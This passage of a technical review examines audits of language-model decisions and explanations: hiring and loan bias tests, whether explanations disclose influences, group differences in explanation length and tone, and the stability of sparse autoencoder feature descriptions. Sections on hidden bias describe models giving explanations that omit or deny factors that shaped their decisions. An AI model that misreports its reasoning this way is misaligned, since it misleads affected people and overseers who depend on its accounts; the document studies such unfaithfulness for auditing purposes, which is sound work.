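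The form of the question can also create an apparent bias. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) used résumés that differed only in details such as community activities. When nine open models had to choose between two candidates, they appeared to select candidates from other backgrounds only 39% as often as Anglo candidates. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time. Chen and Xiao call the 39% figure an artefact, but an employer with one vacancy also has to choose one candidate.

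The models could infer a candidate's background from the text about 76% of the time, but the background changed their suitability scores by less than 0.13 points out of 100. A model can therefore recognise someone's background without using it, and an explanation that omits the background may then be complete.

A better test of the explanations would run each version many times, as Matton and colleagues did with the two nursing candidates. If a model approves one version of an application in 19 of 20 runs and the other in 4 of 20, the edit clearly mattered for that application. Researchers could then count acknowledgements only where the edit changed the approval rate by more than it varies between reruns.

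### The 30% ceiling

The ceiling also excludes some large influences. In one of Arcuschin and colleagues' hiring tests, good English raised the interview rate by 21.5 percentage points. The explanations cited it 79% of the time, so the search dropped it. If the other 21% of the effect went unmentioned, the unmentioned influence was 21.5 × 0.21 = 4.5 points. The same calculation for religion gives 3.7 × 0.876 = 3.2 points, yet only religion counts as a hidden bias.

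The exact level of the ceiling matters less, because most attributes are far from it. Of the attributes with flipped pairs, the models cited 25% in at most a tenth of cases and 56% in more than half. They cited only 8% of the attributes in between 20 and 40% of cases. But chance flips lower all these rates, so moving the ceiling wouldn't correct for them.

It is also unclear what should count as citing an attribute. Under Arcuschin and colleagues' definition, an explanation counts as acknowledging an attribute even if it dismisses it as "not a factor". In some loan decisions, Grok wrote that the applicant's demographics were "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If they did affect the decision, that explanation is false, which is arguably worse than not mentioning them. The model that judged acknowledgements agreed with human annotators in 84 of 100 cases, and most of its errors were finding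 an acknowledgement where the annotators found none.

The search reported 30 hidden biases in other models, and 27 of them don't appear for Grok. Openness about demographics explains only ten of these cases, in which Grok mentioned the attribute. In the other 17, the attribute had no significant effect.

### Edits that change too much

A counterfactual pair is useful only if nothing changes except the attribute being tested. The quality check removed 235 of 556 proposed attributes (42%), including nearly two thirds of those for hiring. For example, to make a candidate look younger, the editing model shortened the work history, which also removed experience.

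Some pairs passed the check even though they differed in more than the intended attribute. In the published example of formal tone, the casual application asks for money to "take a nice vacation", while the formal one adds that the applicant's family will benefit, which could influence a loan officer regardless of tone. The Spanish example adds translation work as well as fluency, which gives the candidate an extra qualification. Changes to names and pronouns introduce far fewer other differences, so the results for gender and race are more convincing than those for tone or language.

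Arcuschin and colleagues also report that only 35 of the 52 biases (67%) have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, even though they say all 52 passed a stricter test. This is probably because the intervals treat the two versions as if they came from separate groups of applicants, while McNemar's test uses the pairing. For the invented loan data, the unpaired interval runs from about −1.3 to 7.3 points, and the paired one from 1.1 to 4.9. The 67% therefore doesn't mean that a third of the biases are noise. The sizes of the effects are less certain, because a test that stops as soon as an effect looks large enough tends to overestimate it.

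### Biased answers and biased reasoning

Turpin and colleagues showed that models could justify stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often biased answers and biased reasoning occur together. The study gave five small open models questions from BBQ, a benchmark covering 11 kinds of social bias. A typical question describes two people from different groups and asks which did something wrong, with "not enough information" as a third option. Llama 3 70B judged whether each chain of thought was biased.

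The correlation between biased answers and biased reasoning was below 0.6 for every model and kind of bias, and it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56 for age, nationality and socioeconomic status. For example, if a model gives 20 biased answers to 100 questions and writes 20 biased chains of thought, a correlation of 0.5 means that 12 cases have both. The other eight biased answers come with reasoning that looks neutral.

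But Rajwal and colleagues counted every answer that differed from the benchmark's as biased. A model that chose "not enough information" when the text named the culprit would count as biased, although it had only made a mistake. If the eight answers with neutral reasoning were mistakes of this kind, there was no bias for the reasoning to leave out. Llama's judgments also contain errors, which would usually lower the correlation further. The results are compatible with hidden bias, but they don't show how common it is.

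Rajwal and colleagues also inserted chains of thought into the prompt. Unbiased chains generally made the answers more accurate and biased ones made them less accurate, so written reasoning can affect the answer even though the two don't always match.

### Systematic and unfair effects

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. Good English may be a fair requirement for a job that involves writing to customers, but is harder to defend as a reason to approve a loan. If it influences either decision, an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete.

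An influence that a model acknowledges can also be unfair. When Grok judged university applications, it sometimes inferred an applicant's ethnicity from their name and wrote that the ethnicity "adds diversity value". Grok disclosed the influence, but testing explanations cannot settle whether it is legal or moral for a university to use ethnicity in this way.

A balanced result doesn't prove that a model is fair either. If a model favoured men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs, the flips in a mixed set of applications could cancel out, and McNemar's test would then detect no bias. Arcuschin and colleagues used a single job description, for an IT role, so their results don't show whether the preference for women depends on the job.

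## Whether different groups get different explanations

Two people can receive the same decision and very different explanations of it. Suppose the complaints company refuses a refund to Emily and to Keisha, who sent identical messages. Emily's letter gives three reasons and lists the documents that would change the outcome. Keisha's letter reads, in full, "Your request does not meet our criteria." A test that compares only decisions would not detect this difference. Researchers look for such differences by holding the decision fixed and comparing the length, tone, hedging, reading level or substance of the explanations.

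### Word scores that fit some groups better

Early studies used attributions and tables of personal data, not text. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured fidelity, which is how well a simple explanation model reproduces the predictions of the model it explains. When LIME explained a neural network that predicted people's incomes, its fidelity differed by 20.6 percentage points between men and women. Men apparently got the less accurate explanations. Fidelity for the worse-served sex was 6.9 points below the average, so the other sex must have made up about a third of the records (6.9/20.6), and women are about a third of that dataset. The gaps were below 2.5 points for hospital and recidivism records.

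A gap in fidelity can hide discrimination. Let a model's approval gap be the difference between two groups' approval rates, and let the error be the explanation's prediction minus the model's. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

explanation's approval gap − model's approval gap = average error for group 1 − average error for group 0.

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 50% of women. If the explanation matches every decision about men but predicts approval for 58% of women, the approval gap appears to be 2 points instead of 10.

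Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, also compared groups on stability, run-to-run agreement and the number of features in each explanation. They found significant differences in 30 of 162 tests, when chance would produce about eight. Stability differed in 5 of 36 tests and run-to-run agreement in 1 of 36. Each test compared only five values per group, so its p-value could hardly fall below 0.008, and none of the 30 differences would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. Dai and colleagues add that a difference in the number of features can accurately reflect the model, which may use more information about one group.

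*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan et al., 2025) applied six attribution methods to five small language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Of 5,040 comparisons between texts about men and texts about women, 72.4% showed a significant difference in the faithfulness, stability or complexity of the explanations. But in more than half of the comparisons, the model's task was to classify a sentence, such as "She takes her to a hospital", as being about a woman or a man. The gender in each text was therefore also its label, and a method that treated the sexes alike could still produce a difference by working better for one label.

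Even equal word scores might not be enough. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) point out in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that groups can differ in how well they can understand an explanation and act on it.

### Five dimensions of a written explanation

Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested written explanations using 80 prompt templates, 20 each for hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each template described a person and a decision, such as a rejected loan, and asked the model to explain the decision. Each had two versions that differed only in the person's race (29 templates), gender (21), age (15), religion (8) or a combination of these (7). Five models answered both versions of each template, which gave 400 pairs of explanations.

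The models hadn't made the decisions, so their explanations can't be faithful or unfaithful in the usual sense. The explanations are more like letters a company might ask a model to write about decisions its staff have already made.

Veldanda compared the explanations on five dimensions, using eight measures:

- *Length* is the number of words and the number of distinct reasons. To count reasons, a program groups sentences whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75.
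- *Tone* is a score from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), calculated by a program called VADER.
- *Hedging* is the weighted number of cautious words divided by the length of the text.
- *Link to the decision* is how much the explanation changes when the model has to justify the opposite decision.
- *Lexical complexity* is the reading level, the share of words that are different from one another, and the share that are technical terms.

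The hedging score of an explanation e is

HDS(e) = Σ w(h) · count(h, e) / |e|,

where |e| is the number of words and the weight w(h) is 3 for words such as "unclear", 2 for words such as "might" and 1 for words such as "generally". The sentence "The applicant's income is unclear and might not cover repayments, which is generally required" has 14 words and scores (3 + 2 + 1)/14 = 0.43.

For the link to the decision, the model explains both the actual decision and its opposite, and the score is

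EFP = 1 − cos(explanation, opposite explanation),

calculated from the embeddings of the two texts. A low score means that the model wrote much the same thing for an approval as for a rejection.

The reading level is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs:

0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59.

All eight measures differed significantly between the two versions, with p-values below 10⁻⁶².

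| Measure | Average gap | Median gap | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 29.9 | 13.5 | 0.46 |
| Distinct reasons | 3.7 | 2.0 | 0.77 |
| Tone | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Hedging | 0.0096 | 0.0059 | 0.81 |
| Reading level, in grades | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.86 |
| Share of different words | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.59 |
| Share of technical terms | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.77 |
| Link to the decision | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.57 |

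By the usual convention, the effect on hedging is large. In practice, the average gap amounts to about one extra "generally" per 100 words.

### A test that noise would pass

These p-values are not evidence that groups receive different explanations. For each pair, Veldanda calculated the absolute gap, |m(A) − m(B)|, then tested whether the typical gap was above zero. An absolute gap can't be negative, so any two texts of different lengths count as evidence of a disparity.

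The test was the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which drops gaps of zero, ranks the rest by size, and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. Here no gap is negative, so 400 gaps of different sizes give a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁷, however small the gaps are. Veldanda reports 2.7 × 10⁻⁶⁷ for four of the eight measures.

The effect size, which is the average absolute gap divided by the standard deviation of those gaps, has the same problem. Suppose names have no effect, and the signed differences between explanations follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ. The absolute gaps then average 0.80σ and have a standard deviation of 0.60σ, so noise alone would produce an effect size of 1.32, larger than any in the table. The real values are lower because a few extreme pairs increase the standard deviation. This also makes it hard to interpret Veldanda's ranking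 of the characteristics by effect size, from religion first to gender last.

As with decisions, comparing explanations for two names from the same group would show how much of the gap between groups is noise. Suppose a model explains four loan rejections, each under the names Emily, Anne and Keisha. The first two names suggest white women and the third a Black woman. The table gives the number of words in each explanation.

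| Loan | Emily | Anne | Keisha | Gap, Emily and Anne | Gap, Emily and Keisha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 104 | 101 | 14 | 11 |
| 2 | 112 | 100 | 99 | 12 | 13 |
| 3 | 85 | 93 | 98 | 8 | 13 |
| 4 | 107 | 97 | 96 | 10 | 11 |

The average gap between Emily and Keisha is 12 words, and all four gaps would count as evidence of disparity under Veldanda's test. But the average gap between Emily and Anne is 11 words, so race accounts for at most one word of the 12-word gap. Keisha's explanations are longer than Emily's in two cases and shorter in two, and the signed differences average zero.

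Veldanda's study doesn't make this comparison. Each template used one pair of names, and Veldanda reports no reruns to measure baseline variation. Setting the temperature to zero, as Veldanda did, doesn't replace the comparison, because changing "Emily" to "Anne" can still change the text.

### The gap between models

The average gap in length was 74.0 words for Qwen3 32B and 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. In some pairs, Qwen3 wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. Veldanda concludes that the most effective remedy is to choose a different model.

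Qwen3's gap in explanation length would be alarming if one group usually got the shorter explanation, but Veldanda doesn't report which group did. The gap may also have a technical cause. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before the explanation, and Veldanda limited each response to 512 tokens and removed the reasoning before counting words. If the reasoning used up most of the limit, almost nothing would remain, whatever the person's name. The other four models had an average gap of about 19 words.

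### Signed differences

Veldanda also reports signed differences, which are better evidence because noise tends to cancel out. An asterisk marks a result significant at the 5% level in a sign test, which counts how often each group has the higher score.

| Comparison | Pairs | Words | Distinct reasons | Tone | Reading level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 105 | +17.3* | +1.25* | +0.01 | −0.46 |
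| Racial minorities minus white people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 | +0.01 | −0.14 |
| Older minus younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Muslims minus Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55* | +0.04 | +0.58* |
| Combined minority traits | 35 | +3.5 | +0.23 | +0.01 | +0.26 |

Differences in tone between groups mostly cancelled out when averaged. The average absolute gap was 0.36, but no group's average tone differed from its comparison group's by more than 0.04. Explanations for racial minorities were only two words shorter on average, and those for women were longer. These results don't match the invented example that opens the study, in which a white man gets a detailed rejection and a Black woman a curt one.

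The averages and effect sizes in the earlier table imply that the signed differences in length have a standard deviation of about 72 words. If that holds for every comparison, the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 31 extra words for women, and from 36 fewer to 8 more for Muslims. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because five models answered each template, so the 105 pairs for gender come from only 21 templates and the 40 for religion from only eight. Veldanda ran 25 of these sign tests (the table omits technical terms), and four were significant, compared with about one expected by chance. There is suggestive evidence that models write more about women, but only weak evidence that they give Muslims fewer reasons.

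### Two prompt remedies

Veldanda tested two added instructions on Qwen3 and GPT-OSS 120B, the models with the largest gaps. The first was to ignore personal characteristics and reason only from objective facts. The second was to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations.

Both instructions reduced the gap between groups in the explanations' link to the decision by 78 to 95%. For GPT-OSS, it fell from 0.344 to about 0.02. Veldanda cautions that explanations may now follow the decision equally well for everyone, or may all have become equally generic. For GPT-OSS, the gap in distinct reasons also fell, from 4.2 to about 3.2. Neither instruction significantly reduced the gaps in word count, tone, hedging or lexical complexity. Qwen3's gap in length rose from 74 to 101 words under the first instruction, although this could be chance.

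Veldanda suggests that the models learned these differences in style during pretraining, so prompts can't remove them. A simpler possibility is that the gaps are mostly the ordinary variation between any two texts. If so, an instruction to treat groups equally has nothing to correct. Running the same instructions on pairs such as Emily and Anne would help distinguish the two possibilities.

### Larger studies of résumé summaries

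*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger design. Four models summarised synthetic résumés for real job postings. The résumés carried names from eight groups defined by race and gender, with 40 first names per group. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth explaining how the candidate suited the job. Each prompt ran twice, which gave 928,568 usable summaries and a baseline for every name.

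The average length of the summaries differed between groups by at most 0.71 tokens, with averages ranging from 85 to 119 tokens. Average tone differed by about 0.01 or less. Some of these differences were statistically significant, but only because the sample was so large. The fixed format left less room for variation than Veldanda's prompts did, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, the results show that group differences can be very small when researchers average over many names.

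Larger differences appeared in the fourth sentence of some summaries. Nghiem and colleagues scored how strongly that sentence presented the candidate as taking initiative, and set a threshold for score differences that only 5% of same-name reruns exceeded. In the three open models, changing the name produced differences above the threshold more often than rerunning did. In GPT-4o-mini, the two rates were close. No group consistently scored higher than the others.

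Most of this instability wasn't specific to race or gender. Of the cases with a large difference between names, 72 to 88% also had a large difference between reruns with the same name. Nghiem and colleagues found that changing the race caused a large difference more often than changing only the gender, and they attribute this to the demographic contrast. However, names within a racial group shared a surname, so changing the race replaced both the first name and the surname, while changing only the gender replaced just the first name. Replacing both with others from the same racial group would show whether race or the size of the edit was responsible.

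These differences can affect later decisions. When a second model scored candidates from the fourth sentence alone, two versions of the same candidate fell on opposite sides of a cut-off of 6 out of 10 in 9 to 10% of comparisons, compared with 3 to 6% when it scored the résumés directly.

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) also tested résumé summaries in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, with 100 names per group and five runs per prompt. They compared average reading ease, reading time and tone, among other measures. Changing the gender made almost no difference for any of the six models. Changing the race produced significant differences in about 17% of tests for Mixtral 8x7B, the most affected model. Their worst result, roughly 20%, is a share of statistical tests, although they describe it as a share of candidates "being depicted in less preferable ways". In that case the candidates'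 extracurricular activities were also changed, so the résumés being summarized contained different facts.

A difference between groups can also be appropriate, especially when it depends on who will read the explanation. A child, for example, may need a simpler one. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), users asked models professional questions and mentioned something about themselves. The reading level of the answers hardly changed with the user's race or gender, but it did change with age and education.

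### Effects of the test itself

An audit's results can depend as much on how it asks its questions as on the names it uses. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, mostly about job applications, loans and medical triage. The models returned only numbers, so the study tests decisions rather than explanations, but its lessons apply to both. None of its 36 planned demographic comparisons was significant after correction. When models ranked four candidates, being listed first helped a candidate by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049, but these estimates are too uncertain to show which effect is larger.

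One of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks nearly produced a false finding. With reworded instructions, applications with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower out of 5. But the Black names in that check happened to be on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01.

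In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) gave eight models 200 stereotyped statements, using 401 prompt templates, and compared the models' answers with their written reasons. The statements were about groups, so the reasons weren't explanations of decisions about individuals. Across five equivalent wordings of a question, 17.1% of answers changed at least once. In a fairer comparison, 10.5% of answers changed across three wordings and 6.3% changed across three identical runs, so more than half of the apparent effect of wording was baseline variation.

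In 34.2% of responses, the model's answer and its reason didn't match. In nearly all of these, the model chose the stereotyped option but didn't endorse the stereotype in its reason. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because some tasks forced the model to choose an option whether or not it agreed. But an audit could find the same model biased based on its answers and unbiased based on its explanations.

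Gan and colleagues also show that an audit that uses more templates is more accurate, even with the same number of responses. With 200 responses per model, an audit based on one template missed the model's overall bias score by 10.6 percentage points on average. Spreading the responses at random over 360 templates reduced the error to 1.9 points.

### Designing a sound test

A test of whether Keisha's letters are worse than Emily's needs several names per group, so that one unusual name can't decide the result. It also needs reruns of every prompt and several wordings of each. For each case, the company would average a measure over the names, runs and wordings for each group, then calculate

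effect = average over cases of (m̄_B − m̄_A),

where m̄_A and m̄_B are the two groups' averages for that case. The sign shows which group gets the longer or more hedged explanation. To estimate the uncertainty, the company should resample whole cases together with their reruns.

Detecting small effects requires large samples. If explanations varied as much as Veldanda's, it would take about 1,600 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of five words. Averaging over reruns would reduce this number only to the extent that the variation is between runs rather than between cases.

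Signed effects, like flipped decisions, can cancel out, so the company should also check whether gaps between groups exceed gaps between names within a group, and calculate the signed effect separately for each type of complaint. It can test the method by adding a known difference, as Vohra and Ravikiran did with their rankings. For example, it could add a ten-word sentence to every letter for one group and check that the measured effect rises by ten words.

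Explanations can match in length and tone but differ in substance. For example, "We refused your refund because the charge was correct" and "We refused your refund because you missed the deadline" give customers different grounds for appeal. Veldanda left out factual correctness because checking it would have required expert judgments. A company that knows why it refused a refund can check this itself by counting how often each group's letters give the real reason and say what the customer can do next.

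## Descriptions of a model's internal features

A description of an internal feature applies to many inputs, so the complaints company could use one to look for faults before they affect a customer. Suppose researchers report that the company's model has a "duplicate payments" feature. The company can rely on the report only if the description fits the feature and other researchers would find the same feature.

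### From activity to a description

As a model reads a word, each layer produces a list of numbers. In Apertus-8B, a Swiss language model, the list has 4,096 numbers, and a single number can respond to many unrelated topics. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list h as a sum of features:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b.

Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and an activation zᵢ, which is zero for most features on any given word. The term b is a constant. The autoencoder's encoder calculates the activations, and its decoder adds up the directions. Training makes the rebuilt list ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping few features active. One autoencoder for Apertus has 65,536 features, of which about 160 are active on an average word.

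This training does not require a feature to mean anything to a person. The descriptions come from automated interpretation, in which one language model describes a feature and a second uses the description to predict where the feature is active.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested four ways of scoring these predictions:

- *Simulation* asks the second model how strongly each text activates the feature. The score is the correlation with the real activations, from −1 to 1.
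- *Detection* asks which texts activate the feature. Guessing scores 0.5.
- *Fuzzing* marks words in a text and asks whether they fit the description. Guessing again scores 0.5.
- *Purity* is high if the texts that activate the feature most are also those that clearly express the described concept.

They used autoencoders for Apertus-8B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 250 features in most experiments. They varied one choice at a time: the corpus of text (four options); the ten passages drawn at random from the 100 that most activated a feature (five draws); the model that wrote the description (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini); and the wording of the description (the original and three paraphrases). Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

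### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance).

A value of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. The table shows two invented cases with three features and two draws.

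| Feature | Case 1, draws 1 and 2 | Case 2, draws 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate payments | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.4 |
| Refund requests | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.2 |
| Late deliveries | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.0 |

In case 1, the features' average scores (0.7, 0.6 and 0.2) have a variance of 0.070. The variance within a feature averages 0.013. Because each average is based on two scores, half of this within-feature variance adds to the variance of the averages. Subtracting it gives a between-feature variance of 0.070 − 0.007 = 0.063, so the ICC is 0.063/(0.063 + 0.013) = 0.83.

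In case 2, the averages have a variance of 0.04 and the within-feature variance is 0.08. Subtracting half of 0.08 from 0.04 gives zero, so the ICC is zero, even though both draws rank the features in the same order. In this version of the ICC, a shift that affects every feature equally counts as unreliability.

The next table gives the measured ICCs, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
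|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Describing model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly depend on how a description is worded. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, however, which may partly explain this. Fuzzing scores are unreliable in every case tested, and none of the three types of score is stable when the random draw is repeated.

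### What the random draw changes

Van der Ben and colleagues attribute 59% of the variance in the simulation score on Pythia to the random draw and less than 7% to the autoencoder's architecture. Their appendix gives 50% and 2%. They conclude that a difference in scores between two papers may reflect different procedures rather than different autoencoders.

Part of the draw's effect was a shift shared by all the features. The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. If the draws had been independent for each of the roughly 240 features, these averages would have differed by only a few hundredths. The Apertus averages followed the same pattern, at 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Perhaps the program reused one random seed, so that each draw took passages with the same ranks for every feature. Based on the published averages and spreads, removing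 the shared shift would raise the ICC only to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus.

Rankings are better evidence because a shift that affects every feature equally can't change them. On Pythia, the ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw shared an average of 0.34 features with the top ten in another, compared with 0.42 for two random lists. When only the wording changed, about seven of the ten stayed the same. A researcher who studies the "ten most interpretable features" from one draw may therefore be studying features that ranked highest by chance.

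The small share of variance attributed to architecture is less convincing. Average simulation scores on Pythia ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across corpora and from 0.60 to 0.76 across architectures, yet the appendix attributes 38% of the variance to the corpus and 2% to architecture. The corpus figure must include changes in individual features, which nobody can measure between architectures because their features don't correspond. By averages alone, architecture matters about as much as the corpus, and the random draw matters more than either.

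### One description, five scores

Gemini Flash described feature 2208 of Pythia in nearly the same way in all five draws, mentioning algebraic equations each time and variable assignments in most draws. The simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the differences in score to the texts used for scoring.

An invented example shows how this can happen. The description is "duplicate payments", and the scoring model predicts activations for four messages.

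| Messages | Real activations | Predictions | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two about duplicate payments, two about deliveries | 9, 8, 2, 1 | 9, 9, 1, 1 | 0.99 |
| Four about duplicate payments | 9, 8, 8, 7 | 8, 9, 8, 9 | −0.71 |

The description is right both times, but in the second row the scoring model can't use it to identify which of four similar messages activates the feature slightly more.

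Small samples make this worse. The paper describes simulation as predicting word by word, but its published prompt produces one number per text. If a score depends on ten texts and the true correlation is 0.3, 95% of scores will fall between about −0.4 and 0.8. That range covers all five scores for feature 2208.

The feature's detection score was 0.65 every time, but detection is a coarse measure. The score is based on yes-or-no answers about ten activating texts and ten others, so it can change only in steps of 0.05.

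Checking that two descriptions are similar is therefore no substitute for scoring them again. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws, and advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top lists overlap less than twice as much as they would by chance.

### When a change of corpus should matter

A low ICC across corpora can reflect a real property of the features. For example, a feature that responds to comments in program code has little to respond to in Wikipedia, so its description should score differently there. A feature's description can also legitimately change between corpora. One Pythia feature's description was about bacteria and infection on general text, but about computer viruses on code. Its simulation score stayed between 0.69 and 0.88, so the feature may respond to a broad idea of infection that covers both.

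Van der Ben and colleagues reply that scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, two collections of general text, where specialisation is a less likely explanation. But changing the corpus also changes the passages, so some of this disagreement comes from using a different sample. Comparing two separate samples of the Pile would show how much scores vary from sampling alone.

### Training the autoencoder again

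Retraining a language model can change its word scores because the model itself has changed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the language model fixed and retrained only the autoencoder, using the same data in the same order but a different random seed.

Features have no natural order, so feature 12 in one autoencoder may correspond to feature 3,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one with an algorithm that maximizes total cosine similarity, separately for the encoder and the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7.

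Two autoencoders for Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42% of their features. Two for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

A feature can have a description that scores well and still not recur in a second autoencoder. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 for detection. The feature paired with it in the second autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short strings of letters inside longer words.

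Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found more agreement between runs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Their autoencoders were smaller, with 16,384 features, and they compared only the decoder directions, which is a more lenient test.

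The unstable features mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to roughly compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. Removing the unstable features still did less damage to the reconstructed activations and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the stable ones.

Unstable features also tended to lie in a region of the model's activity that the other autoencoders covered with different features. For example, one autoencoder might have separate, perpendicular features for duplicate charges, wrong amounts and late fees, while another has a single feature pointing equally toward all three. That feature's cosine similarity to each of the three is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, which is too low to count as a match, even though both autoencoders represent payment problems.

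Measuring the stability of features across seeds can reveal a failure that description scores miss. Descriptions could still score well on a GPT-2 model with random weights, as the earlier comparison of trained and random Pythia models also found, but the share of features that recurred across seeds fell sharply.

Sparse autoencoders learn more of the same features when they are trained on more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Yet the autoencoder trained on the least data reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as the one trained on the most, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that individual features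 will recur.

Even these match rates may be inflated. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the feature has the same number in both autoencoders, which would be very unlikely unless both had started from the same random weights. Different seeds would probably lower the match rates.

### Edits that switch features on and off

Li and colleagues searched for disruptive edits and found that changing one token could greatly alter which features were active. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested ordinary paraphrases and measured how often a feature active on the original text stayed active.

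Some autoencoders keep only the k highest-scoring features. Suppose k is 2 and a complaint gives "duplicate payments" a score of 5.10, "refund requests" 3.02 and "anger" 3.01. If a paraphrase lowers "refund requests" to 3.00, "anger" replaces it, even though the score fell by only 0.02.

After a paraphrase, 94% of the active features closest to the cut-off switched off, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Raising k from 32 to 128 made the autoencoders more accurate but lowered the survival rate of rare features from 0.65 to 0.50. The number of features in an autoencoder made little difference.

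Common features nearly always survived, but this comparison isn't quite fair, because Huang and colleagues call a feature common if it is active at least half the time, and such a feature would often be active on an unrelated text too. They count features active 0.5 to 5% of the time as rare and leave out anything rarer. In Gerasimov and colleagues' autoencoders, even the stable features were active only 0.44% of the time on average.

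Some changes in features are systematic. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, edited 1,000 prompts and examined 27 autoencoders for eight language models. In all 27, adding irrelevant context or wrapping the request in a new format produced stronger recurring changes than editing words or punctuation. They then picked features that had repeatedly moved in one direction and tested them on new edits of the same kinds. These features moved the same way 95% of the time, compared with 76% for features chosen at random from those with large changes. An auditor could learn which features a company's standard prompt template tends to shift, and avoid mistaking that shift for a response to something in the complaint.

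### Attribution graphs before and after an edit

An attribution graph traces how active features led to the answer, which a list of those features doesn't show. For the complaint, the graph might run from the words "charged" and "twice" to a "duplicate payments" feature and then to the label "billing". Researchers build the graph with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate a step of the model's computation. Each feature in the graph has an activation and an estimated influence on the output.

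In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared the graphs of three small models before and after adding one irrelevant word to a question. Their "core" features are the quarter whose activation varied least across the prompts, and their "variant" features are the quarter whose activation varied most. The table shows the average changes on school science questions.

| Added word | Core: activation | Core: influence | Variant: activation | Variant: influence |
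|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, such as "please" | −40% | −27% | +108% | +17% |
| Random, such as "banana" | −32% | −26% | +155% | +55% |
| Mildly rude, such as "silly" | −32% | −21% | +114% | +21% |
| Insulting, such as "idiot" | −42% | −39% | +145% | +27% |
| Profane | −39% | −24% | +163% | +70% |

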